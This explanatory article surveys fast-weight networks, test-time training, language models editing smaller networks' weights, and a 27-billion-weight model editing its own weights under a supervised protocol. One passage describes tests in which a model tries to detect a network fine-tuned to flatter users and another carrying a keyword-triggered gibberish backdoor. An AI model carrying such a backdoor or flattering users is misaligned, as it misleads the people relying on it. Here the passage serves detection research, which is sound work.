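In the last write, the difference is (1, 1) − (3, 5) = (−2, −4). Multiplying it by the key (1, 0) changes only the first column of *W*, so the new value replaces the old one and the other pair stays the same. Adding the new value without subtracting the old one would have left (4, 6) under the first key. With *η* = 0.5, the matrix would have returned (2, 3), halfway between the old value and the new.

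The example works because the two keys do not overlap, and a matrix with two columns has room for only two such keys. If the network then stores (3.2, 3.8) under the key (0.6, 0.8), that key returns the right value, but (1, 0) now returns (1.6, 1) instead of (1, 1). Schlag and colleagues point out that any fixed-size matrix reaches this limit once an input supplies more pairs than there are non-overlapping keys.

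The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent, moving *W* in the direction that reduces the squared difference between *v* and *Wk*. A layer that uses it therefore trains a little on every token, towards a target that the network itself produced.

### A practical self-modifying matrix

In a fast-weight network the slow weights never change in use, so the way it learns stays the same. A second network could rewrite the slow weights, but its own weights would then be fixed, and adding more networks would always leave the last one fixed. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by using a single matrix for everything. For each input, the matrix produces the layer's output along with a key, a step size and a query that retrieves the new value from the same matrix. The delta rule then changes the whole matrix, including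 the parts that will produce the next key and step size. Gradient training sets only the starting values.

They tested it on images and video games rather than language. In the first test, a network saw one or five labelled examples of each of five image categories and then classified a new image. The self-modifying matrix did about as well as DeltaNet, the delta-rule network with fixed slow weights. With five examples per category from a set of photographs, it scored 61.4% and DeltaNet scored 62.7%.

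A harder test switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, without warning. The two networks did equally well on the characters, but on the photographs the self-modifying matrix scored 53.3% and DeltaNet scored 50.4%.

The best test of self-modification used games. Irie and colleagues trained agents on six games at once and scored them on levels they had not seen. One agent kept only the part of the matrix that produces the output, so it could not change itself. It had 959,000 trainable weights, close to the full version's 968,000.

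| Agent | Score on new levels | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot modify itself | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| DeltaNet | 18.6 | 1.7 |
| Self-modifying matrix | 20.0 | 1.8 |

The 4.7-point advantage over the agent that could not change itself is more than twice the spread, but the 1.4-point advantage over DeltaNet is within it. Changing weights during play clearly helped, but the games provide little evidence that also changing the update rule helped further.

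The benefit also depended on keeping the changes for a whole game. When the researchers reset the matrix every 50 steps, the score fell to 16.1. They always reset it at the end of a game, so no changes carried over to the next one. They chose games that need little memory to isolate the effect of self-modification, though they concede that the effects of self-modification and memory are hard to separate. They also warn that there is no guarantee a network's changes to itself will serve its training objective in the long run.

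### Training on the text being read

Later work applied the same idea to long documents. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A fixed-size memory keeps the computation per token constant but has to compress what it stores.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, made the memory a small model in its own right, either a single matrix or a two-layer network. As their test-time-training layer reads, it takes gradient steps on a self-made exercise, predicting one summary of a token from another:

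error = ‖*f*(*θ*ₖ*x*; *W*) − *θ*ᵥ*x*‖²

Here *x* is the token's hidden state and *f* is the small model, whose weights *W* change as the layer processes tokens. Ordinary training sets *θ*ₖ and *θ*ᵥ, which determine what the two summaries contain, and they stay fixed in use. If *f* is a single matrix, the update rule is again the delta rule.

In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, predictions kept improving as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba, a rival design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. A comparison on a model with 125 million weights suggests why. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 14.05 when the layer computed every step from its starting weights, and fell to 12.35 when it updated its weights every 16 tokens and computed each step from the latest ones. What the layer had just learned therefore affected what it learned next. The two-layer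 version was still slow to run.

Titans, a design from Google Research, adds control over what the memory keeps. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update a memory network, *M*, with two rules:

*S*(new) = *η* × *S*(old) − *θ* × gradient

*M*(new) = (1 − *α*) × *M*(old) + *S*(new)

The gradient comes from the error in retrieving the current token's value from its key. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise" because it is large when the value differs from what the memory would have returned. A surprising event can matter for many tokens after the error has shrunk, so *S* carries some of the earlier surprise forward. The term *α* erases old content, and *α* = 1 clears the memory entirely. The network computes *η*, *θ* and *α* afresh for each token, but the weights that compute them stay fixed while it runs.

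Behrouz and colleagues tested models of up to 760 million weights. They report that Titans beat ordinary models with the same attention window and could find facts planted in texts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a smaller reimplementation, partly supports these results. It found that the memory recovers information lost when a text is cut into chunks, but that updating the memory alone did not produce meaningful learning when the rest of the model was frozen. This could make it hard to add such a memory to a language model that is already trained, which is the aim of *Titan-Llama* (2026).

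*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) removed the special memory and updated ordinary neurons in the last quarter of the model's layers. The model learns from its error in predicting the next token, as it did in its original training. After every 1,000 or so tokens, it takes one gradient step on the text it has just read. When it writes a long answer, it also trains on its own words. Each updated layer has a second set of neurons that stay fixed while the model runs, to protect earlier knowledge from catastrophic forgetting.

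Updating a model's weights while it runs does little unless the model was trained for it. In a small experiment on a network without attention, the updates barely helped when the weights had been trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers instead simulated the updates during training and chose starting weights that predicted well after being updated, the same network predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

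In models with 3 billion weights, the method predicted text better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. It trained 3.4 times slower on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training.

It did badly at recalling details. The researchers hid a pass-key in a long passage and asked for it back. The model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to find anything earlier in its updated weights:

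| Length of passage (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention found the key | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Updating model found the key | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of passage inside the 8,000-token window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

The updating model found the key about as often as the key happened to fall inside the model's window. The updated weights apparently held nothing usable about the key, although they improved the model's predictions of ordinary text. Tandon and colleagues expected this because their method compresses the text and drops details that seem irrelevant.

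Their results also raise doubts about the claim for Titans. A related layer, which learns to retrieve values from keys as Titans does, found the pass-key 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens. But they did not test Titans itself, and the Titans experiments used a different benchmark.

### Memories that change at different speeds

A model with fast weights has one set of weights that changes constantly and another that never changes after training. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare current language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. They propose models whose parts update at a range of speeds between these two extremes. Fast parts adapt quickly but soon forget. Slower parts keep what they learn for longer, and may hold enough to restore some of what a fast part loses.

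Their model, HOPE, combines this range of memories with a version of Titans that learns its own update rule, reviving the aim of the 1993 design. Each part compresses its own stream of input and changes in response to its own error. Behrouz and colleagues call their designs proofs of concept and report promising results on learning a new language, learning new categories in stages and answering questions about new documents. These tasks test continual learning, which the long-text experiments on Titans did not cover.

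A network that controls its own changes can become unstable, because an oversized change may lead to an even larger one. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to images, limits the size of each update, and proves that the limited updates cannot amplify differences in the memory. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the Titans memory to learning from recorded behaviour, and *ParaTTT* (2026) looks for ways to run deep memories in parallel.

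### Fast weights in released models

Some models that people can download already have layers with fast weights. Fan and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models mix Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule with a mechanism for forgetting, so Qwen3.5 changes a matrix inside itself as it processes a user's text. According to the survey *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), several other efficient designs, including Mamba2, are also fast-weight systems with different update rules.

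That matrix is designed to last only for the conversation. In these networks it normally starts at zero, and the layer builds it up from the tokens of the current text. An operator could write software that saves the matrix and loads it again later, much as chatbot memory features save notes. The lasting change would then depend on that software, since the layer itself doesn't preserve the matrix.

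### Does a rule fixed in advance count?

Irie and colleagues view a network's weights as its program. On that view, a network that updates its weights while running rewrites its own program. This can be called change without reprogramming because no person wrote or chose the new values. The designers fixed only the general form of the update, training found the starting weights, and the input determined the changes from there. In the self-referential versions, even the keys and step sizes come from weights that the network has altered.

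One argument against calling this self-modification is that the designers' rule never changes, so a delta-rule layer could be no more self-modifying than a thermostat. Sun and colleagues describe the changing weights in their layers as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter", a running memory that passes from one token to the next. They also prove that ordinary attention fits their definition of a test-time-training layer if the small model inside it stores every earlier token and averages over them. If updating *W* counts as self-modification, then so does any language model's reading of a prompt, and the term can't distinguish this case from in-context learning.

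That proof weakens the argument from the word "weights", because the same calculation can be described with or without that word. But in the 2022 games, the agent that could change its matrix did better than a near-identical one that could not, so the difference is more than a matter of naming. The games are evidence only of adaptation within a game, because the reset at the end removed whatever the agent had learned.

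In terms of the five questions, part of the network's weights change, the network computes and applies each change, and nobody decides whether to keep it. Some designs erase old content, but none tests whether an update helps before using it. The change lasts until the end of the text, so it is closer to a long prompt than to retraining. It would last longer only if an operator kept the updated neurons from one user to the next in a model like Tandon and colleagues'.

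## GPT-6 Astra edits the weights of smaller networks

Networks with fast weights change themselves by a formula that their designers built in. A language model can also change another network by reading its weights and writing new ones directly, without gradient training. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT call this weight-space programming. In a blog post of 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they reported giving the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and asking it to describe what the networks did, repair them or write new ones.

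### A model that could not stop

The main experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, one of the Alibaba models with fast-weight layers. It has about 800 million weights and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating a passage that begins "Wait" until the software cuts it off at 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached that limit.

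Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics. Astra could read and edit the weights in a Python session, but could not use gradients. It had practice problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks and a budget of up to 50 "forward passes". A pass here means a request to run Qwen on a batch of problems, rather than the usual single calculation. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that one request could hold hundreds of examples. The best attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service failure.

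Astra traced the loops to one direction in Qwen's hidden state, a fixed pattern across the state's 1,024 numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. Each layer has 3,584 neurons, and each neuron has 1,024 outgoing weights that determine what it adds to the hidden state. Astra found that neurons in layers 15 and 19 were adding the pattern associated with looping. It chose 64 neurons in each of those layers and subtracted the pattern from their outgoing weights. This changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the model.

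### The arithmetic of removing a direction

The standard formula for removing a direction is

*W*(new) = *W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*

Here *W* is a matrix in which each column holds one neuron's outgoing weights. The direction *u* is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying *u*ᵀ by *W* gives the amount each neuron writes along *u*, and multiplying *u* by the result turns those amounts back into columns of weights. The number *α* is the share of these weights to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

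In a small example, the hidden state has two numbers, there are two neurons, and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of *W* are (3, 2) and (4, 1). Neuron 1 writes the first column, (3, 4), and neuron 2 writes the second, (2, 1). The amount along *u* is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for neuron 1 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for neuron 2.

| | Writes before | Part along *u* | Writes after, *α* = 1 | Writes after, *α* = 0.5 |
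|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 2) |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) |

Neuron 1 wrote only the unwanted pattern, so full removal leaves it with no output. Neuron 2 also wrote something else, which it still writes. When both neurons fire at strength 1, the layer now adds (0.8, −0.6) to the hidden state instead of (5, 5), and the new vector has no component along *u*.

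The change has the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update, with −*αu* as the column *B* and *u*ᵀ*W* as the row *A*. But Astra found the direction *u* by examining Qwen's weights and its answers to the practice problems, not by gradient training.

### An obstacle removed

Takehi and colleagues tested the edited models on problems that Astra had not practised on. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions. The figures are percentages:

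| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| Edited with 10 passes | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| Edited with 25 passes | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| Edited with 50 passes | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

Qwen's score rose because the edits let it finish more of its answers. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra. Before the edits, Qwen finished only 6.7% of its MATH-500 answers, but all of the finished ones were correct. It could evidently solve more problems than its score suggested, though the problems it finished were probably the easier ones. After Claude's edits, 77% to 85% of the finished answers were correct.

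Takehi and colleagues also ran a control on Google's Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. With budgets of 5, 10, 25 and 50 passes, Astra changed Gemma's MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.0%, 7.6%, 7.7% and 7.0%, respectively. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) attributes the failure to the type of mistakes Gemma made, which were ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra with no single local cause. Claude did no better in Kundu's repeat, where the score moved from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. As Takehi and colleagues say, the edit to Qwen therefore removed an obstacle but added no mathematical ability.

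Later work has tried to write new behaviour into a model. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four leading models a few examples of a task and asked them to edit a weaker model so that it could do the task without the examples in its prompt. In most runs the editors measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's hidden state and wrote that shift into its weights. The edited models matched fine-tuning on the same examples across six tasks, but did worse when the wording of the prompt changed. Because the shift came from the weaker model's own response to the examples, the edits mostly made permanent what it could already do with the examples in its prompt. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that current models are not yet precise enough to repair a fault without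 damaging other abilities.

### A car, three video games and Go

Astra also repaired a network that drives a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump a ramp, but the network had learned to drive straight at the ramp, where it stalled, and it failed in all 256 trial runs. Without tools or any way to run tests, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Astra had added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network then drives.

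Kundu ran two versions of this test. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and all five of Claude's edits raised its success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. In the other, a lunar lander hovered and never landed, and the five edits brought it down between the flags in 68% to 86% of attempts. In nine of the ten edits, Claude replaced what the network had learned instead of repairing it, by switching off the trained units and putting in a controller it already knew. For the lander, Claude rebuilt a hand-written program from memory. That program comes with the simulator and lands between the flags 80% of the time without any neural network.

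Writing a network from nothing avoids the question of what to preserve. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the rules and source code of three simplified Atari games and asked for a complete set of weights in one reply. They compared the results with networks of the same size that they had trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reran this experiment during a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They also asked Astra to write its strategy as an ordinary Python program. The table gives average scores per game:

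| | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's network, MIT | 517.4 | 53.2 | 53.1 |
| Astra's networks, average in the London rerun | 456.9 | 66.2 | 25.5 |
| Astra's Python program | 695.7 | 127.0 | No result |
| PPO after 100 million steps | 15.8 | 25.8 | 5.6 |
| PPO after 500 million steps | 25.3 | 55.2 | 88.9 |

The twentyfold lead on Breakout is due in large part to a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues point out that a well-tuned PPO network scored about 679 on the same game in a 2024 study, though that study's set-up may differ. Astra's Python program also scored higher than its networks, so putting the strategy into weights lowered the score.

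The Breakout network is in effect a program written as network weights. Its first layer computes where the ball will land and its second moves the paddle there, using only 815 of the 20,486 available weights. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network back into Python, both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra also wrote good networks for a mirrored and an upside-down Breakout that the researchers had invented, so it was not copying a network it had seen before. Those networks scored 515 on average, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either variant.

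Rules for recognising handwritten digits are much harder to write down. Astra's networks identified 49.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 82.0% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for a trained network of the same size.

For Go on a small 9×9 board, Astra wrote a network with about 1.5 million weights in a Python session. Before Astra had run it, the network won 54% to 55% of its games against each of two small PPO networks. With feedback from 50 passes, it won 81% to 84%. Against the strongest opponent, a PPO network of equal size that had trained on about 20 million games, it won 26% to 43% without passes and 70% to 79% with 50. None of the opponents was an established Go program.

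### Sorting the evidence

The eight experiments differ in the strength of their evidence. In *Weight-Space Programming*, a post in his AI newsletter, Maier (2026) considers the evidence strong for the edits to Qwen and the car and for the networks written from scratch, because Takehi and colleagues measured the outcomes over hundreds or thousands of trials. He considers the evidence weaker for the tests in which Astra only read weights, because each relies on three or four correct answers. He also praises the team for publishing every prompt, reply and piece of code.

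Maier has reservations about the Qwen result. Astra made only one attempt at each budget, so nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ. Going from 10 to 25 passes barely changed the MATH-500 score and lowered IFEval by 9 points, but going to 50 passes tripled the MATH-500 score. Astra may have needed the extra evidence, or one run may have found the right direction by luck. Claude's runs give some support to the luck explanation, since Claude reached 51.4% with only 10 passes. But the comparison is imperfect, because Kundu gave Claude summaries of Qwen's hidden states that Astra may not have had.

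His other objection is that the post doesn't compare the edit with a simpler way of stopping the loops. The obvious one is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that divides every token's score before the software turns the scores into probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Suppose the token that continues a loop scores 2 points more than the only alternative. At temperature 0.6, the model picks that token 97% of the time and has about an even chance of staying in the loop for 20 tokens. At temperature 1.0, it picks the token 88% of the time, and the chance of staying in the loop falls to about 8%.

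Takehi and colleagues ran Qwen at a temperature of 0.6. In Kundu's single-sample tests on MATH-500, the unedited model scored 7.8% at 0.6 and 19.6% at 1.0, where fewer of its answers reached the length limit. A user could raise the temperature without editing any weights. Qwen can also answer without writing out its reasoning first. On four easy problems, none of 256 answers produced this way reached the limit, but this is weak evidence about competition problems.

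Claude's edits themselves contained a temperature change. It scaled down the last set of numbers before the output, which has the same effect as raising the temperature and strengthening a penalty on words already used. It also lowered the score of "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Kundu tested the scaling alone to separate the two parts of the 50-pass edit:

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the length limit |
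|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 93.3 |
| Scaling only | 20.9 | 39.4 | 52.2 | 79.0 |
| Full edit | 58.1 | 68.2 | 54.2 | 32.7 |

The temperature effect accounts for just over a quarter of the gain on MATH-500, about half on GSM8K and nearly all on IFEval. Astra's edit did not change the temperature and reached 48.1% on MATH-500, well above the score from scaling, so it did more than changing that setting would have. But Claude reached a higher score by adjusting a few output tokens, which changed 6,144 weights compared with Astra's 131,072. Neither study compared the edits with ordinary fine-tuning or with a direction found by existing interpretability tools.

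Claude's success also weakens the case that Astra had found the cause of the loops. Two quite different edits stopped most of the loops, so a higher score doesn't prove that they started in layers 15 and 19. Claude had also considered removing an internal direction, but rejected the idea because the difference between looping and finished answers also reflected how hard the problems were. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a helpful edit may come from search rather than understanding. Astra could have used both, since it had 80 Python runs and 50 rounds of feedback.

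### How well Astra reads a network

In the reading tests, Astra named the game that each of four small networks played and the shape that each of three image generators drew. In the London rerun, it again named all the games, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so its answers did depend on them.

Much of the information was easy to find, however. Each weight in a game network's first layer belongs to a known square of the board and a known kind of object, so a person can see the paddle's row or the walls of a maze in a simple plot of those weights. To test Astra on something less familiar, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra named the game and found all nine holes, but it mostly missed how the game worked, and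 thought that the player collected moles by stepping on them.

Astra's clearest failure was in identifying a model trained to flatter. Takehi and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of Gemma models, one to answer honestly and the other to agree with whatever the user suggested, and asked Astra which was the flatterer. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see which words each model's attention heads focused on, it chose correctly for all three pairs. Maier notes that random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

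Claude identified the flattering model from weights alone in all six attempts. However, it had the table that links the models' internal numbers to words, which Astra may have lacked. The six attempts also covered only three pairs of models, and both attempts on each pair pointed to the same attention head, so the evidence is closer to three independent guesses than to six.

Finding a suspicious model is also easier than saying what is wrong with it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra identified the bad one in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were present throughout training, and in 7 out of 10 when they came only at the end, which could be chance. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour, so it would not have known what to repair. Qwen's fault was unusually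 easy to notice, because anyone who ran the model could see it repeating itself.

Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who took no part in the work, told the Hindustan Times that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Some details fit this explanation. In one test, Astra multiplied weight matrices together to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, a method other researchers had published and nobody had mentioned to it. But the invented versions of Breakout show that Astra can also apply what it learned to networks that did not exist before, so its skill is more than recall even if Barez is right about where it came from.

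### Who changed what

SEAL's model wrote training text, and fine-tuning software calculated the new weights from it. In the Qwen experiment, Astra chose the new weights itself, wrote the edit in Python and judged it by the practice results. People chose the model to repair, the practice problems and the budget, and measured the final version on the tests. The edit also lasted. Takehi and colleagues published it as an exact list of changes, and Maier reports that an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran its evaluation.

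Astra edited Qwen's weights, and Qwen had no part in diagnosing the fault behind its looping answers or choosing the remedy. Astra's own weights did not change. The networks Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than it, and it had no access to its own weights, so the experiments don't show whether it could find and repair a fault in itself.

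## A 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights

Unlike Astra, the language model that Fan and colleagues studied had access to its own weights. They gave it that access and asked it to become better at mathematics. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, has about 27 billion weights and belongs to the same Alibaba family as the small model that Astra repaired. Their November 2026 preprint is the most direct evidence so far on whether a language model can change itself when neither a person nor a training algorithm chooses the new weights.

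### What happens in a session

The model edits its weights during a conversation with the researchers' software. Before the conversation starts, the model answers 256 practice problems and the software grades them. The practice set contains 3,000 mathematics problems with reference answers, and the researchers held out another 1,000 problems. The conversation opens with a summary of how many answers were right, how many ran out of tokens, how many of those were repeating themselves, and how often a finished answer was right.

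At each turn the model explains its next step in a few sentences and then does one of three things:

- run Python code that reads or replaces its weights, up to 200 times in a session,
- answer practice problems with its original weights, its edited weights or both,
- record its hidden states on texts of its choice.

Answering problems and recording hidden states both count toward a budget of 20 "forward passes". As in the Astra experiments, one pass is a request that can cover many problems. The Python session blocks gradients and edits to a few parts of the network, and it cannot run the model by itself. After at most two and a half to three and a half hours, the software submits whatever edit the model has saved. The model is instructed to leave no edit if nothing helped.

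The model reasons and writes code with its original weights throughout. Its edits affect only the test runs, so a bad edit can't stop it from detecting the damage. The model also doesn't benefit from its good edits for the rest of the session.

### A paired test on four problems

To test an edit, the software has the original and edited versions answer the same problems, so neither can score higher by getting easier ones. Both versions also use the same random seeds, which fix the random choices the software makes when picking tokens.

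Suppose each version answers four problems twice:

| Problem | Original, right answers | Edited, right answers | Difference in share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −0.5 |

The average difference is 0.25, so the edit appears to add 25 points. The test also reports a standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary with a different choice of problems:

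SE = √( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) )

Here *dᵢ* is the difference for one problem, *d̄* is the average difference and *m* is the number of problems. In the example this comes to √(1.25 / 12), or about 0.32. A gain of 25 points with a standard error of 32 is almost no evidence of a real improvement. If 400 problems showed the same mix of differences, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the gain would be hard to doubt.

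Fan and colleagues used a permutation test for the held-out problems. If an edit has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The software flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average is at least as high as the real one. The example has three non-zero differences, which gives eight possible combinations of signs. Three of the eight give an average of 0.25 or more, so *p* = 3/8 = 0.375. The researchers required *p* below 0.05, and they fixed the problems, the number of answers and this threshold before running the evaluation.

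The unedited model can give two different answers to the same problem even with the same random seed, so a single answer that changes from wrong to right is not evidence that the edit worked.

### The edit at layer 8

Fan and colleagues ran their sessions under two protocols. In the first, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit.

The first session under these rules allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and about 35% of the model's practice answers reached that limit. One of them ended by repeating four sentences, including "I will write it out", until the software cut it off. The model compared its hidden states across the last hundred tokens and found that they returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It took the difference between this answer and a finished one as the direction of the loop, and removed half of it from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems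 the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, and the model decided to withdraw it.

Tests at that limit were slow, so the researchers gave the next session a limit of 4,096 tokens. It went as follows:

1. *Symptom.* The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the practice problems, but 96% of its finished answers were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and too long.
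2. *Late layers.* It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and edited layers 56 and 48 along the direction in which they differed. Most tests showed the edited version doing worse.
3. *An early layer.* After eight passes without a success, it guessed that the habit might start earlier in the network, and tried layer 8.
4. *The edit.* It averaged the layer-8 hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. It then removed 5% of this direction from the two matrices through which the layer writes its output, using the formula from the Astra experiments.
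5. *Tests.* Paired tests on 20, 30 and 39 practice problems showed gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points, and the model submitted the edit.

These three tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because each one included the problems from the test before. With each of the 39 problems counted once, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. The problems also came from the same practice set that the model had used to find the edit.

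On 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the full 16,384 tokens, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The edited model gave 289 right answers where the original was wrong, and the reverse happened 247 times, a net gain of 42 answers out of 3,920. The permutation test gave *p* = 0.038, just below the significance threshold, but it was set up to detect only improvement. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.08, which is above the threshold.

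The model's description of its edit as removing an "excessive reasoning" direction is not quite accurate. The edit made the layer's output differ slightly less between finished and unfinished answers. It did not push answers towards finishing, because the formula multiplies the direction by itself and so gives the same result whichever way the direction points.

### Eight sessions with an outside check

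In the second protocol the model could test up to four edits side by side, and the instructions told it to test the parts of an edit separately. The researchers also reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see. Before a submission, the software tested the edit on 256 of these and showed the model the result, and the model then submitted or withdrew. Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions:

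| Session | The edit | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Held-out accuracy (original 57.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one bias by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Subtract five times a measured direction in the last layer | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn |
| 5 | Raise the decay rate in layer 62 | 0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Lower the decay rate in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdrawn |
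| 8 | Raise the same bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be chance (*p* < 0.00001 for each), but the gain in session 1 could easily be chance.

The edit in session 2 used the formula for removing a direction, with the share set to 5. A share of 1 removes the direction completely. A share of 5 instead reverses the sign of the layer's output along that direction and makes it four times as large.

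The best edit, from session 8, changed how fast the model forgets. Qwen's linear-attention layers are the fast-weight layers that keep a fixed-size memory of the text. In layers of this kind, the share of the memory that survives one more token is

share kept = exp( −*a* × ln(1 + e^(*s* + *b*)) )

where *a* is a decay rate and *b* a bias, both set by training, and *s* is a number the layer computes from the token. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *s* + *b* is −2. The layer keeps 98.7% of its memory at each token and has 28% of it left after 100 tokens. Raising *b* by 0.5 lowers the first figure to 98.0% and the second to 13%. The model's own explanation was that faster forgetting would stop long reasoning from getting stuck. It could also make the model worse at using something it read much earlier. Fan and colleagues evaluated this edit only on mathematics problems, which are short, so nobody knows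 whether it did.

They also write that over the eight sessions "the model in use only gets better", but that depends on the order in which the sessions happened to run. Every session starts from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaces the previous one, so the gains do not accumulate. The procedure does not compare a new edit with the one it replaces. If session 8 had come first and session 1 last, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. Three results in random order will be in rising order one time in six.

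The check on reserved problems was a rough guide. It measured a gain of 2.5 points for both session 1 and session 8, but on held-out problems one edit added 0.5 points and the other 6.6. The check limited answers to 4,096 tokens and had a standard error of 1.2 points. It still helped the model reject two edits that had almost no effect.

### More answers that finish

The successful edits had one main effect, which was that more answers finished before the token limit. The last column here follows from the other two:

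| Version | Right answers | Answers that ran out of tokens | Right answers among those that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

Finished answers were right 86% of the time both before and after the edits. The gains therefore resemble those from Astra's repair of the smaller Qwen, where the edit let the model use an ability it already had. The steady accuracy still matters, because an edit that simply cut the reasoning short would probably have produced more wrong answers.

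A higher token limit might have helped as much as the edit did. Fan and colleagues report no run above 16,384 tokens, but in their sessions, on the same 256 practice problems, the unedited model was right 18.8% of the time with 4,096 tokens and 61.7% with 16,384. On the held-out problems, it was repeating itself in only about one in six of its unfinished answers. In the rest it was still producing new text, and with more tokens it would probably have reached an answer in some of them. The edit does have an advantage, since extra tokens require more computing on every question and the edit adds none once the model has it.

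The researchers didn't try other sampling settings either. Raising the temperature more than doubled the score of the smaller Qwen in Kundu's tests, but that model looped on most problems. A higher temperature would probably help the 27-billion-weight model less, because few of its unfinished answers are loops.

### Repairing a damaged copy

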